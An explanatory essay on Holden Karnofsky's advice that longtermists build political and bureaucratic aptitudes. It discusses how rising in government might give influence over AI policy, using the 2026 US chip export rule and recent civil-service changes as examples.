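# Holden Karnofsky's advice on political and bureaucratic careers, and its use in AI governance

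## Karnofsky's case for choosing an aptitude before a cause

*My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* is an essay that Holden Karnofsky posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 June 2021. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism is the view, common in the movement, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Karnofsky advised longtermists early in their careers to find out what they could become very good at, and to worry less about which problem they would end up working on. One of the options in the essay, "political and bureaucratic aptitudes", is the ability to advance in a government or similar institution and influence its decisions from within. It has an obvious use in AI governance, which covers the laws, rules, institutions and decisions that shape the development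 and use of AI. Karnofsky's passage on this option doesn't mention AI, and the connection comes from one of the passage's examples, Karnofsky's other remarks and later writers.

Karnofsky wrote as a funder. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Open Philanthropy, which gives away the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, according to the profile *Holden Karnofsky* by METR, an AI evaluation group he once advised. When Open Philanthropy split its leadership between two chief executives in June 2021, he kept the grants on AI and pandemics, along with efforts to increase the number of people trying to safeguard the long-run future, as he explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. His readers' careers were therefore partly his professional concern. He left Open Philanthropy in April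 2024 and joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, according to LessWrong's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

### Cause, path and aptitude

A cause is a problem someone might work on, such as AI risk or pandemic prevention. Someone who starts from causes decides which problem matters most, then looks for a job working on it. A path is a planned sequence of jobs leading to a particular role, often within one cause. Karnofsky associated paths with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He used "aptitude" to mean a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and carry from one cause to another. Besides political and bureaucratic work, the essay covers organisation building, research on longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security and academia.

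Karnofsky illustrated the difference in August 2021 on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, speaking with Rob Wiblin, then the nonprofit's head of research. He imagined two project managers. One hopes the job will lead to project management at an effective altruist organisation. The other has no destination in mind and is trying to get good at managing projects and find out whether they can. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations have all the project managers they need, but a job nobody foresaw has appeared, perhaps at an AI company outside the movement, where a valued manager gets a say in important decisions. Karnofsky thinks the second manager had been asking the more useful question, whether to continue or try a different aptitude.

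He chose the ending, and the planner would have done just as well with a different one. The two managers may even have held the same job for years. They differ in what evidence each was watching for and when each would have quit.

Wiblin found the line between an aptitude and a path blurry, and Karnofsky agreed that it was somewhat fuzzy, since academia is practically a path already. Political and bureaucratic work also seems close to being a path, because Karnofsky tells people to settle on an institution first and then succeed by its standards. The choice of subject stays open, however. On the podcast he said that many government roles do not require a whole career in one area, so someone who has worked on science and technology need not have worked on AI. It is less clear that seniority in one institution would count for much in another.

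### The argument

Karnofsky's case begins with his view that most people's best guess about where they will be working in ten years is wrong, except in careers with a clear path that people must join early. He had said much the same to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in January 2014, in the organization's *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*. He said there that the best careers mostly belong to people who tried several things and ended up somewhere they had not expected. The supply of useful jobs also changes. At the start of *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a later list on his blog, Karnofsky warns that he expects its contents to change a lot from year to year. He offers no figures on how often people mispredict their careers, but the claim is modest and most readers could check it against people they know.

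Performance in a current job is much easier to observe. Employees hear from managers and colleagues how well they are doing, whereas someone who applies for an AI job and fails to get it may have learned only that there were few vacancies. Richard Ngo had made this point about political institutions in *The career and the community* (2019). It would be hard to tell a student to gamble a career on becoming a senior executive at the World Bank, but after a couple of years on that track, the student's chances should be much clearer.

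Longtermists have a further reason to rely on such signals, since they mostly cannot measure the good they do. When he announced the new leadership structure, Karnofsky wrote that some key premises of longtermist work would probably not become very clear for decades. When Wiblin asked why aptitudes should be easier to judge than the alternatives, Karnofsky said he was not really sure, but he then gave a fair reason. Doing well in the first year of a twenty-year plan is weak evidence of how the fifteenth year will go, while a project manager who keeps winning promotions will probably keep getting better at managing projects.

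People can also take their skills with them when they change causes. In the 2014 interview, Karnofsky gave the example of a tobacco salesperson who becomes excellent at selling. That person could move to fundraising for a charity at any time, but would struggle to become equally good at something unrelated. If the type of work is harder to change later than the cause, it makes sense to get the type of work right first and choose the cause when more is known about which causes matter.

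Todd objected that networks depend on causes, because a few years at GiveWell, at a consultancy and at an art gallery would produce three very different sets of contacts. Karnofsky replied that good work at any high-status organisation brings a good network. Wiblin argued on the podcast that getting into a field often requires already knowing the field and the people in it. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said that an AI policy adviser will have to build up expertise in AI at some point, though it can wait. He added that managers may never need to, and that some of the best AI scientists he knew had been biologists or physicists who caught up very fast. His claim is therefore weaker than the salesperson example suggests, and its strength varies with the aptitude.

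The claim also assumes that a skill keeps its value for as long as it takes to build, an assumption that looks less safe than it did in 2021. When 80,000 Hours announced a revised edition of its career guide in 2026, the new material it listed included how AI automation should affect which skills people specialise in.

### Variance within and between aptitudes

Karnofsky's case depends mostly on his last claim, that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them". He argues that an outstanding person at any of the aptitudes in the essay has enormous expected impact, and that a person barely hanging on to a job has much less, even when the job sounds more important. One reason is that employers want the incredible candidate far more than the great one, and the great one far more than the good one. The other is that people who do excellent work come to know others who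 do, which brings opportunities that nobody could have planned. In 2014 he had made the argument in terms of rare, very large successes, citing the agricultural researcher Norman Borlaug. He doubted that any analysis in advance would have identified agricultural research as the most important cause.

On the podcast, Karnofsky stated the claim more carefully. He said that the differences a person can predict among causes or paths usually matter less than the differences in how good that person will turn out to be at them, or that the two are at least close.

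This reasoning has a gap, because a wide spread of results among the people in a field does not show that any one person's results would vary much between fields. Suppose the best civil servants achieve a hundred times as much as the typical one, and the same is true of software engineers. Those spreads would not help someone who would be in the top tenth of either group choose between them, and the importance of each field could decide the choice.

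Todd was roughly in this position. He told Karnofsky that he had tried three options, had seemed able to become good at all of them, and had not found it useful to ask which he would be best at. He also said that the best-established predictors of success at work, such as intelligence, conscientiousness and grit, are general ones. Karnofsky suggested that general traits are probably just easier to study, and said that someone who tries three jobs and is clearly excelling in one should take that one. This is sensible advice for people with uneven strengths, but it does not help someone who does well in all three jobs.

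Karnofsky included only aptitudes that seemed to have relatively high potential for longtermist goals, and he told Wiblin that plenty of others were much less likely to lead anywhere good. He would back a future most valuable player in professional basketball over someone who would barely finish a doctorate in AI, but in almost all real cases he would recommend AI research over basketball. His list therefore already depends on a judgement about what the world needs. He declined to rank the aptitudes on it because he thought any ranking would be a wild guess.

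### Two rules of thumb and a fallback

Karnofsky draws two rules from this. The first is to minimise N, the number of people more in demand than you for a given aptitude, or, less formally, to do what you will succeed at. Taken literally, this rule would favour tiny specialisms in which almost anyone can come first, so it works only when applied to the filtered list. The second is to take intuitions and feelings seriously when deciding what to try next. He thinks that good careers involve a lot of experimentation and that people learn faster when they follow their curiosity, though he does not claim that instincts are usually right.

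The essay also suggests ways to help for people who never get a job that bears directly on longtermist goals. They can introduce friends and colleagues to longtermist ideas without pestering them, improve community events by attending, tell the organisers what puts them off, and give or save money. Karnofsky also mentions raising children, a little awkwardly. On the podcast he put most weight on being someone others look up to and being ready to switch jobs. He thinks a successful person who would take a large pay cut and perhaps move house if their skills suddenly became relevant has a higher expected impact than someone barely holding on to a job that everyone on the Forum admires. He also thinks this readiness is hard to maintain and requires savings, deliberate psychological preparation and continuing ties to other longtermists.

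Wiblin worried that people might lose interest in doing good after years without doing any visible good. Karnofsky answered that anyone who cannot get excited about such work should look for a job they find more exciting. His answer addresses people who are unhappy in the work but not those who grow comfortable in it. Later in the same conversation, he said that a successful person might refuse to switch because they were comfortable.

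The fallback was also a response to a shortage of AI-related jobs that has since eased. In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (January 2024), Karnofsky pointed to a good number of promising AI-related jobs at well-developed organisations for people with little prior knowledge of AI.

He set limits on the approach. The podcast's show notes recommend using it alongside frameworks from 80,000 Hours and others. He advises someone with two exciting job offers, one of them in AI, to take the AI job if they share his view of AI's importance. He told Wiblin that once a person is very good at something and has stopped growing quickly, he simply tries to find them a way to work on AI. At the end of the essay, he discourages readers from making a radically different decision because of what they imagine some adviser would want.

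### How far the evidence goes

Karnofsky said on the podcast that it is hard to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice, and that most of his own came from looking at people he thought were doing great things and asking how they got there. This method is prone to selection bias, because his sample would have left out people who put skill first and achieved little, as well as most of those who planned a path and failed.

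The categories are also loose enough to accommodate apparent counterexamples. When asked for examples, Karnofsky said the approach described nearly everyone he knew, but that his own employees could count either way, since they had taken jobs that looked high-impact and also suited them. Wiblin's acquaintances had mostly gone straight for impact and done well, but they had also been good at the work. Neither cited any study that followed people from the start of their careers.

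Some of Karnofsky's argument does not depend on his sample of friends. Performance is easier to observe than eventual impact, distant jobs are hard to predict, and many skills transfer between causes, with the qualifications he accepted. Only the claim about variance relies on the successful cases, and it seems reasonable to treat it as a hunch that will be right for some people.

About six months after reading the essay, a commenter on the Forum judged that it had probably been net-negative for their plans, because it had suggested that they could carry on with life as normal while paying slightly more attention to a few skills. They recommended instead starting with what has to happen in the world, then identifying the skills that would help and learning them. They allowed that safer advice may suit a large audience, since a community whose members all take long shots will consist mostly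 of people who failed, but they objected on behalf of the few who ought to take the risk. They also admitted that their own new course probably neglected career capital (the skills, contacts, credentials, reputation and savings that improve a person's later options).

This is one person's account, but Karnofsky had described the same effect and approved of it. He said he often ends up giving people permission to do what they already wanted, and that this spares them a period of burnout in a job they had chosen by calculation. His view and this account can both be right, since they may apply to different readers.

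A person can work backwards from the world's needs without predicting their own post in twenty years, which would raise the forecasting problem again. They can be fairly confident that governments will have to make important decisions about AI without knowing which office will make them, and that is enough to put government on the list of things to try. They can then decide whether to stay based on fit.

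## How rising in an institution is meant to give influence over AI decisions

The kind of political or bureaucratic career Karnofsky recommends starts in an entry-level job and leads, perhaps decades later, to a say in important decisions. He explains how in only a few paragraphs of the 2021 essay.

The first step is to choose an institution, or a small set of them. Karnofsky suggests asking yourself where you could be reasonably happy, productive and motivated for a long time while following the institution's rules. He also suggests asking people late in their careers there how long it takes to reach the kind of post you want, what daily life will be like until then and what you will have to do to succeed. The newcomer then takes essentially any job the institution offers and tries to do it well by the institution's own standards. Karnofsky expects that advancing on almost any track is a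 good start, even if the track has nothing to do with the long-run future. Later the person moves to a part of the institution that handles something relevant and uses their position, or the network that came with it, to get the institution to give long-run concerns more weight.

The last step separates this aptitude from organisation building, which also involves doing well inside an organisation. A good operations manager at a charity helps it pursue its existing priorities, whereas the official Karnofsky describes is trying to change the institution's priorities.

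The move to a relevant part of the institution is the least supported step. Karnofsky thinks someone who is generally advancing has reasonably good odds of making this move, but he gives no figure. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* reduces the risk of ending up somewhere irrelevant by advising readers to identify institutions that could matter for the problems they think most pressing before gaining experience and seniority. For someone considering a national government, the two approaches may not differ much in practice, since some part of most large governments buys, funds or regulates AI.

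According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide to where people who worry about AI risk might work, most federal agency staff are career civil servants who stay when the presidency changes hands. Political appointees typically fill the most senior posts and leave with the administration. A civil servant can therefore meet every expectation and still report to political appointees throughout their career.

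### Richard Danzig

Karnofsky gives two examples of the aptitude. One is a group of people taking security studies degrees at Georgetown University and heading into government, though it was too early to know their results. The other, which connects the passage to AI, is Richard Danzig, a lawyer who was US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001.

In 2018 Danzig published *Technology Roulette* with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that technological superiority does not equal security. He expected complex, opaque technologies, including AI, to produce accidents, unplanned interactions and sabotage, and he expected the American military to sometimes lose control of what it had created. Deterrence would not prevent accidents, since it only discourages attacks. He recommended that countries agree on ways of reporting accidents, share controls and make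 common contingency plans.

Danzig is a better example of having influence than of rising to it through an institution. He held political appointments under two presidents and did not work his way up from whatever job was available. He wrote the report seventeen years after leaving the Navy post, when he had a reputation and contacts but no longer ran anything. That fits Karnofsky's remark that an influential network can substitute for a position, though it shows little about how a 23-year-old could build such a network.

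### An AI decision made by officials

A recent American rule better illustrates the kind of decision there is to influence. US export controls already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a rule to close this gap.

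The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre serving Chinese companies on a significant scale. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), sets out the details, many of which officials could have decided differently. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres are counted together. A company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also adds licence requirements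 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence.

Officials have more discretion afterwards. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reported that the rule lets Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decide, within wide limits, which buyers need additional safeguards. An earlier rule, from January 2026, shows how much can depend on how officials review applications. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China, provided that exporters met strict conditions. The rule's text in the Federal Register leaves BIS and other reviewing agencies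 to decide from the records the applicant supplies.

Someone who spent ten years rising through BIS in order to write the November rule might have ended up publishing another department's text. *The US AI policy landscape* identifies BIS as the body that specifies which items the government controls and where they can go, which might lead an ambitious official to work there. But in announcing the rule, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finalising it. Both accounts can be true, since BIS issues such rules whoever drafts them.

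This supports Karnofsky's advice to stay flexible and his interest in networks, because someone trusted by colleagues across several departments would have had more chances to be consulted. It is also evidence against simply equating rank with influence. The public accounts name departments but not drafters, so they don't show whether any one official's opinion changed the threshold.

Officials also had limited control over the direction of policy. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. A civil servant who had spent two years on the framework would have seen most of that work undone.

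### How much one official controls

80,000 Hours tries to quantify the influence available by dividing the US government's annual discretionary spending, the $1.7 trillion not already committed by existing law, by the number of people at various levels. This gives $425 million for each of about 4,000 political appointees. Including the roughly 8,000 members of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the career civil service, lowers the figure to $142 million per person. It is $4.6 million for each of the 370,000 federal employees in the Washington area, and about $700,000 for each federal employee nationwide, excluding the postal service.

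These shares overlap because the method credits the same dollar to the appointee, the senior executive below and the analyst below both. Each of the four calculations divides up the entire $1.7 trillion, so together they allocate $6.8 trillion. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours acknowledges substantial double counting and guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones.

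A senior official who oversees $425 million usually cannot redirect it, because Congress has set purposes for much of the money and superiors have views about the rest. If an appointee could improve the use of one per cent, that would be $4.25 million a year, which is still a lot to depend on one person's judgement. The one per cent is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real share.

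For AI, spending may be the wrong measure. Federal departments spent $69 million on national AI research institutes in 2024, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, which is about a sixth of one appointee's notional budget. The chip rule involves very little federal money but could matter far more. 80,000 Hours makes the general point that much of what governments do is regulation and foreign policy, and it treats budgets as a rough proxy.

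80,000 Hours tells motivated graduates of top universities that they have a significant chance of reaching high levels, and supports this by saying that about 1 in 30 federal employees in Washington are in the Senior Executive Service. Dividing 370,000 employees by 12,000 gives about 31, but the 12,000 includes political appointees. Counting only the 8,000 senior executives gives 1 in 46, and the share is lower still because some of them work outside Washington.

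Both versions give a ratio of posts, but an entrant's chance of promotion depends on how many people join for each senior vacancy. An office might have 30 junior posts and one senior post that is always filled from inside. If juniors stay for three years and the senior person for ten, about 100 people join per vacancy, and an entrant's chance is around 1 in 100. With the same ratio of posts, if juniors stay for 30 years and the senior person for five, about five people join per vacancy, and the chance is around 1 in 5. A talented graduate who is determined to stay may well have better odds than 1 in 30, but the ratio is not evidence of that.

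80,000 Hours also estimates that a congressional staffer has about a 1 in 40 chance of being elected to Congress. This is at least the right kind of estimate, because it is based on people who have already entered a political career.

### What research shows about individual officials

Economists have also tried to measure whether it matters who holds a public job. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), Michael Carlos Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi compared the prices that different buyers paid for narrowly defined items, using data on 16 million public purchases in Russia. Some procurement officials worked with several organisations, and organisations used several officials, so the economists could separate the effect of the official from that of the organisation. Officials and organisations together accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in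 prices. They also found that giving preference to domestic suppliers improved results substantially, but only where less effective officials ran the purchasing.

This is good evidence that the people who carry out a policy affect how well it works. It is weaker evidence for Karnofsky's mechanism, because a procurement officer who buys paper at a good price is helping the institution with a goal it already had. The 39 per cent also includes the effect of the organisations.

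Research on people at the top is less encouraging. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2019), Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun studied the chief executives of English public hospitals. They found little evidence that individual chief executives changed their hospitals' performance, even though hospitals paid some considerably more than others, as if they expected them to perform better. The result may not apply to ministries, and performance data may miss some of a chief executive's effects. Still, it gives reason to doubt that influence grows steadily with seniority.

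80,000 Hours gives examples of individual officials who had a large influence. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and a month later received her first drug to review, thalidomide. She insisted on more testing despite pressure from the manufacturer. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in only 17 in the United States. 80,000 Hours also spoke to a junior British civil servant who, through discussions with senior colleagues, determined how £250 million was spent, because ministers were scrutinising only larger sums. It collected similar stories from American officials, which it says it did not check.

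Kelsey had not risen through the ranks, but her job gave her the power to hold up an approval, and she used it in her first weeks. The British official had room to act because nobody above her was paying close attention. 80,000 Hours sensibly concludes from such cases that openings tend to appear where leaders want a change but have no detailed view of it, and where details have large effects. In the case of the chip rule, most officials probably could not influence the president's policy towards China, but they may have been able to influence the definition of a linked data centre.

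### Whether expertise can wait

Kelsey could resist the manufacturer partly because she knew pharmacology, so her case gives some support to Wiblin's objection that skills do not carry over so easily into an unfamiliar field. Karnofsky replied that people can gain expertise later, even in policy advising, where they can find out early on whether they are good at advising by working on an unrelated subject.

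*The US AI policy landscape* takes a similar view of early jobs. An intern in Congress will not specialise in AI risk and may spend much of the time answering phones, but will learn how policy gets made and meet people who matter later. As an exception, the guide suggests that readers who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years focus on AI sooner. 80,000 Hours describes two ways in, through an institution or through a speciality acquired in academia or a think tank. It adds that many policymakers remain generalists and so need expert advisers they can trust.

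A capable generalist could run the process for the chip rule, work out which department would object and get the text published on time, but would probably struggle to decide whether 12,000,000 is a sensible threshold. That requires some idea of what a Chinese AI company could do with 760 H100s, and of how easily it could spread its work across several sites to stay under the limit. A trusted adviser can help, but an official who knows nothing about the subject will also have trouble choosing one.

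Karnofsky's reply therefore works for entering an institution and getting early promotions, but not for the last step of influencing its policy. Pushing an institution towards a badly designed policy could be worse than leaving it alone. 80,000 Hours warns that even talented, well-meaning people can do harm in government because it is hard to know what makes things better.

### Whose priorities the official serves

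The other objection concerns legitimacy. Civil servants are unelected, and their job is to carry out policies that others have chosen. If an official arrives intending to give longtermist goals more weight, colleagues and voters can reasonably ask whom that official is working for.

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also thought that licensing advanced AI could protect the leading companies from competition, and some of those companies had ties to Open Philanthropy.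 Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

Horizon responds that it is nonpartisan, takes no policy positions and does not direct fellows' work, which is up to the offices that host them. This addresses the suspicion that fellows take orders, but not the effect of choosing who becomes a fellow. A donor with strong views about AI who pays for AI staff can change the mix of advice that legislators hear without contacting a fellow.

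In the programme's defence, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress under a similar arrangement since 1973, and offices that lack technical staff often welcome the help. Companies also spend around $4 billion a year on federal lobbying, according to 80,000 Hours. But lobbyists have to disclose their clients, and fellows work inside the office as staff. Disclosing who pays the fellows seems like the minimum, and it would not settle whether one donor should pay for so many.

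Karnofsky does not discuss legitimacy in this passage. He writes about raising the salience of certain goals, which officials can do through ordinary conduct. An official who writes a memo about the risk of losing control of AI systems is doing an adviser's normal work, and a minister is free to ignore the memo. It becomes a problem if the official uses their position to bring about something that superiors would reject if they understood it. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever their own opinions. The same expectation applies in some form to most government jobs.

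The opposite danger is that the institution changes the official. Someone who spends fifteen years meeting an employer's expectations may come to share them, and those who never did may have left. 80,000 Hours warns that people who advance hear less frank feedback and are more tempted to act dishonestly to keep their influence. It advises them to work on good character early and have friends who will keep them honest. Karnofsky's advice to stay in touch with other longtermists would serve a similar purpose. But close ties to a movement also make outsiders suspicious, so following this advice would make the first problem somewhat worse.

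80,000 Hours suggests that officials should have some clear advantage over a typical employee, such as giving ministers more evidence-based advice, contributing specialist knowledge or paying more attention to long-run effects. Most ministers would welcome the first two but may not want the third, in which case the official has to decide how often to raise long-run effects.

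## How to test fit and judge progress

An official may spend decades serving priorities that other people chose, and anyone who couldn't stand this should find out early. Karnofsky asks where you could be happy while following the institution's rules, but outsiders can easily answer this badly because they mostly don't know the rules.

Some of the unwritten requirements are social. People with experience of Washington told 80,000 Hours that networking and internal bureaucratic politics matter a lot in the city's culture. The nonprofit also knows people who entered promising policy jobs and later found the culture a terrible fit. Specialist posts and less partisan subjects involve less networking and bureaucratic politics. A candidate also doesn't have to love politics. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*, a guide to campaign work and running for office, suggests that people who are somewhat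 wary of politics may even fit better, because power and party loyalty are less likely to distort their thinking.

People can also check their eligibility for free. The American posts that 80,000 Hours considers most relevant to its priority problems are open only to citizens or heavily favour them, and a security clearance requires citizenship. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* says that drug use also matters for a clearance, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it.

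The next step is to talk to late-career staff, as Karnofsky recommends. 80,000 Hours estimates that speaking to someone in the field takes a couple of hours. It also recommends talking to people only a couple of steps ahead, which seems wise, since someone who joined thirty years ago may describe a promotion system that no longer exists. Both groups consist of people who stayed, so it would make sense to also talk to someone who left.

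*Testing your fit for policy careers* (2025), on the website Emerging Technology Policy Careers, is a guide by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI fellows in government. It is about whether the reader would enjoy policy work, or a particular role within it, or be miserable. The distinction between the field and the role matters because someone who hates working in a congressional office might do well in a technical agency. Readers can also fill in an interest form on the site, and Horizon may then be able to match them with suitable opportunities.

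An internship takes a couple of months, and *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* counts policy internships among the best tests of fit. 80,000 Hours points students to semesters in Washington and to the Virtual Student Federal Service, which offers part-time remote placements. A remote intern can learn whether the work is interesting but will see little of the office politics. Often people can only find out whether the work suits them by taking a real job, and 80,000 Hours advises those who take one to be willing to switch after a year or more if it does not.

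### The two signs of being on track

Karnofsky calls a person "on track" if they show signs of developing an aptitude well enough to continue. In political and bureaucratic work, he looks first at how quickly and impressively the person is advancing by the institution's own standards. More experienced colleagues can help judge this, and he considers it a further good sign if the person has colleagues who will answer honestly.

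On the podcast, Karnofsky estimated that peers or close connections in government could say after about a year how a newcomer was doing. They might say that the newcomer was moving up at a good rate, or was stalling and had something about them that colleagues, or "the system", disliked. He allows longer, two to three years, for people testing themselves as communicators. A year is probably long enough to spot someone clearly unsuited to government work, but it seems short for predicting who will run a department, because first-year officials mostly do junior tasks.

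The other sign is how sustainable the work feels. Karnofsky asks this about every aptitude but gives it special weight here, because he thinks how long people stay and how consistently they meet explicit and implicit expectations are among the main things that determine who advances in these institutions. On this view, enjoying the work is evidence about future success as well as a benefit in itself.

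Endurance matters more in some institutions than in others. According to 80,000 Hours, legislative leaders allocate committee places and floor time by seniority, loyalty and how vulnerable a member looks at the next election, so a newly elected member may need years to build influence. Campaigns give competent people more responsibility quickly, but they pay poorly, often require staff to move and burn many of them out. Someone who thrives for one election cycle has shown that they can work hard under pressure, but this is little evidence of how they would do over fifteen years in a ministry.

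### When promotion misleads

80,000 Hours warns that the speed of promotion in Congress often depends less on ability than on timing and turnover. Good offices lose fewer people, so they tend to promote more slowly than bad ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much promotion can depend on an office's turnover rather than an aide's ability. Maya and Daniel are junior aides in two congressional offices. Maya's office is an unhappy place that people keep leaving, and she gets a senior post within two years. Nobody leaves Daniel's office, and after two years he still has the job he started with. Suppose that 90 per cent of strong aides and 75 per cent of mediocre ones in Maya's office are promoted within two years, compared with 15 per cent and 3 per cent in Daniel's. An observer who initially thought each of them equally likely to be strong or mediocre should now put the chance of being strong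 at about 55 per cent for Maya and 47 per cent for Daniel, so the observer has learned almost nothing about their ability from who was promoted.

The opposite results would have been more informative. If Maya's office had not promoted her, the estimate for her would have dropped to about 29 per cent, while a promotion for Daniel would have raised his to about 83 per cent. A promotion is good evidence when it is unusual for that office, and a newcomer can't know how common promotions are there without asking someone who has been there for years.

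Daniel could also look for signs that do not depend on a vacancy. 80,000 Hours describes "getting visibility", which includes being invited to meetings with other agencies and being asked for input on decisions. It would also help to apply Karnofsky's test for people who build and run organisations, which is whether their closest colleagues are impressive, are enthusiastic about them and would give them a glowing reference.

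People also told 80,000 Hours that merit matters to a degree in US government work but isn't the main factor in who succeeds. Fast promotion is still evidence of fit for advancing, so Karnofsky's test remains useful for that purpose. If an agency rewards people for being well connected and easy to work with, someone it promotes quickly probably has those qualities and will probably keep rising. But the promotion is weaker evidence that the person's policy advice is good.

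Good judgement about how to use a post needs a separate test, because an official might win promotion for publishing the chip rule on time even if its threshold was badly chosen. The threshold's effects may take years to appear, and the official may have moved on by then. Frances Kelsey received a presidential award for holding up thalidomide, but only in 1962, after the harm elsewhere had become obvious. If the drug had been safe, the same caution might have looked like obstruction.

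Karnofsky's two signs do not cover this. Officials could partly fill the gap by writing down what they expect a policy to do, showing their reasoning to specialists who have no say over their careers, and checking the prediction later. This takes little effort, and an official could start in a junior post, when mistakes usually matter less.

### Changes to the US civil service in 2025 and 2026

All these tests work better when an institution's rules are fairly stable. The US federal government's rules have changed a good deal since Karnofsky wrote his advice.

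The Presidential Management Fellows programme used to give newcomers an early signal that many agencies recognised. President Carter created it in 1977 to attract people with advanced degrees and exceptional management potential. Fellows were expected to become leaders in the federal workforce, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025), an Associated Press report. The White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy*, an executive order of 19 February 2025, directed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, to end the programme. By March, amid much wider cuts to federal jobs, hundreds of fellows had lost their posts or were on administrative leave, according to Fortune.

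OPM completed the closure in August. *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) sets out the terms for the fewer than 650 fellows who remained. OPM had already cancelled the announcement of the 2025 finalists. It then cut the programme from two years to one, and gave fellows who had served more than a year until 31 December to move into a regular post or leave. It also dropped the requirements for a developmental assignment of four to six months, which had let fellows try different work, 80 hours of training a year, and certification by a review board, which had formally judged their progress.

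OPM argued that the programme had spread well beyond its original purpose and that agencies could hire the same people by other means. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, objected in its *Statement on the termination of the Presidential Management Fellows Program* that the programme was highly competitive, based on merit and had developed leaders for more than 40 years. Both may be right. Agencies can still recruit graduates, but graduates have lost a way to compare themselves with strong candidates from across the government. 80,000 Hours' list of fellowships to consider still includes the programme, which has ended.

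Fellows who lost their jobs in early 2025 learned very little about their own aptitude from it. OPM described those who remained as "top talent that is high achieving and motivated" in the same notice that shortened their appointments. All the fellows learned how insecure the route could be, which bears on whether they could sustain it.

A second change affects people who have already advanced. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule issued in February, lets agencies move career posts that influence policy into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies can dismiss employees in these posts without the usual procedures, and the employees cannot appeal. The category revives Schedule F, which President Trump created in 2020 and President Biden abolished in 2021. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan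 to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) reported that an estimated 50,000 employees would be affected and that about 94 per cent of public comments opposed the proposal.

The first transfers were smaller. FedManager reported in *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions* that an executive order moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, roughly 97 per cent of them at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. In June, Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* that the positions included some in the defence, state and homeland security departments. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that by August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert. Agencies had begun advertising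 vacancies in the new category, according to Wagner (2026) in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*.

Even 50,000 people would be only about 2 per cent of the 2.3 million federal employees whom 80,000 Hours counts outside the postal service. But they would hold posts that influence policy, the kind Karnofsky's advice aims at. A successful official may now lose the right to appeal against dismissal on the way to GS-15. Someone asking how sustainable a federal career feels should therefore consider the senior job as well as the current one, and ask senior staff which posts in their office are in the category.

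Whether promotion becomes a better or worse signal depends on how managers use their new power. OPM says that supervisors have great difficulty removing people for poor performance or misconduct, and that agencies will still fill these career posts on a nonpartisan basis. The June order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, also tells agencies to reward outstanding work. If managers behave as OPM intends, keeping and advancing in such a post would be stronger evidence of good performance than before. The Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* calls the rule a "thinly veiled attempt to centralize executive power" and a step towards a modern spoils system, in which jobs reward political loyalty. If the Partnership is right, keeping such a post would partly show that an official agreed with the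 administration or kept quiet.

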